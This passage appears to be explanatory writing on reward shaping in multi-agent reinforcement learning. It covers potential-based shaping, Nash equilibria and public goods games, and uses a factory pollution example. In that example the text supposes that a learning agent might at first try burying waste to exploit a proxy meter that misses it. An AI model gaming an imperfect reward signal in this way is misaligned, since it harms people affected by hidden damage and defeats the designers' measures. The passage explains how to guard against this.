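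Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several agents in 2011. They showed that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged, although it can affect which equilibrium the agents learn. It therefore can't produce cooperation in a single round of the public goods game, where the only equilibrium for selfish players is to contribute nothing. It might help polluters who face a fixed group fine reach the better of their two stable outcomes, at 6 units each rather than 10. The inequity-averse reward is not potential-based, and in the analysis by Hughes and colleagues it works partly by creating an equilibrium with some cooperators.

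Designers can combine the two approaches when they have an accurate but slow measure of harm and a quick but crude proxy. In the factory example, suppose year-end tests of the river and wells reveal all the damage. The planner can base the real penalty on those tests and use the river meter only in the potential, to give the agent an early signal. The meter would still miss burying, and the agent might try it at first, but burying would cost 65 euros after the tests, compared with 20 for treatment. A poor proxy used this way can't make a harmful policy the best one, but it may slow learning, and an agent with limited training may never reach the best policy.
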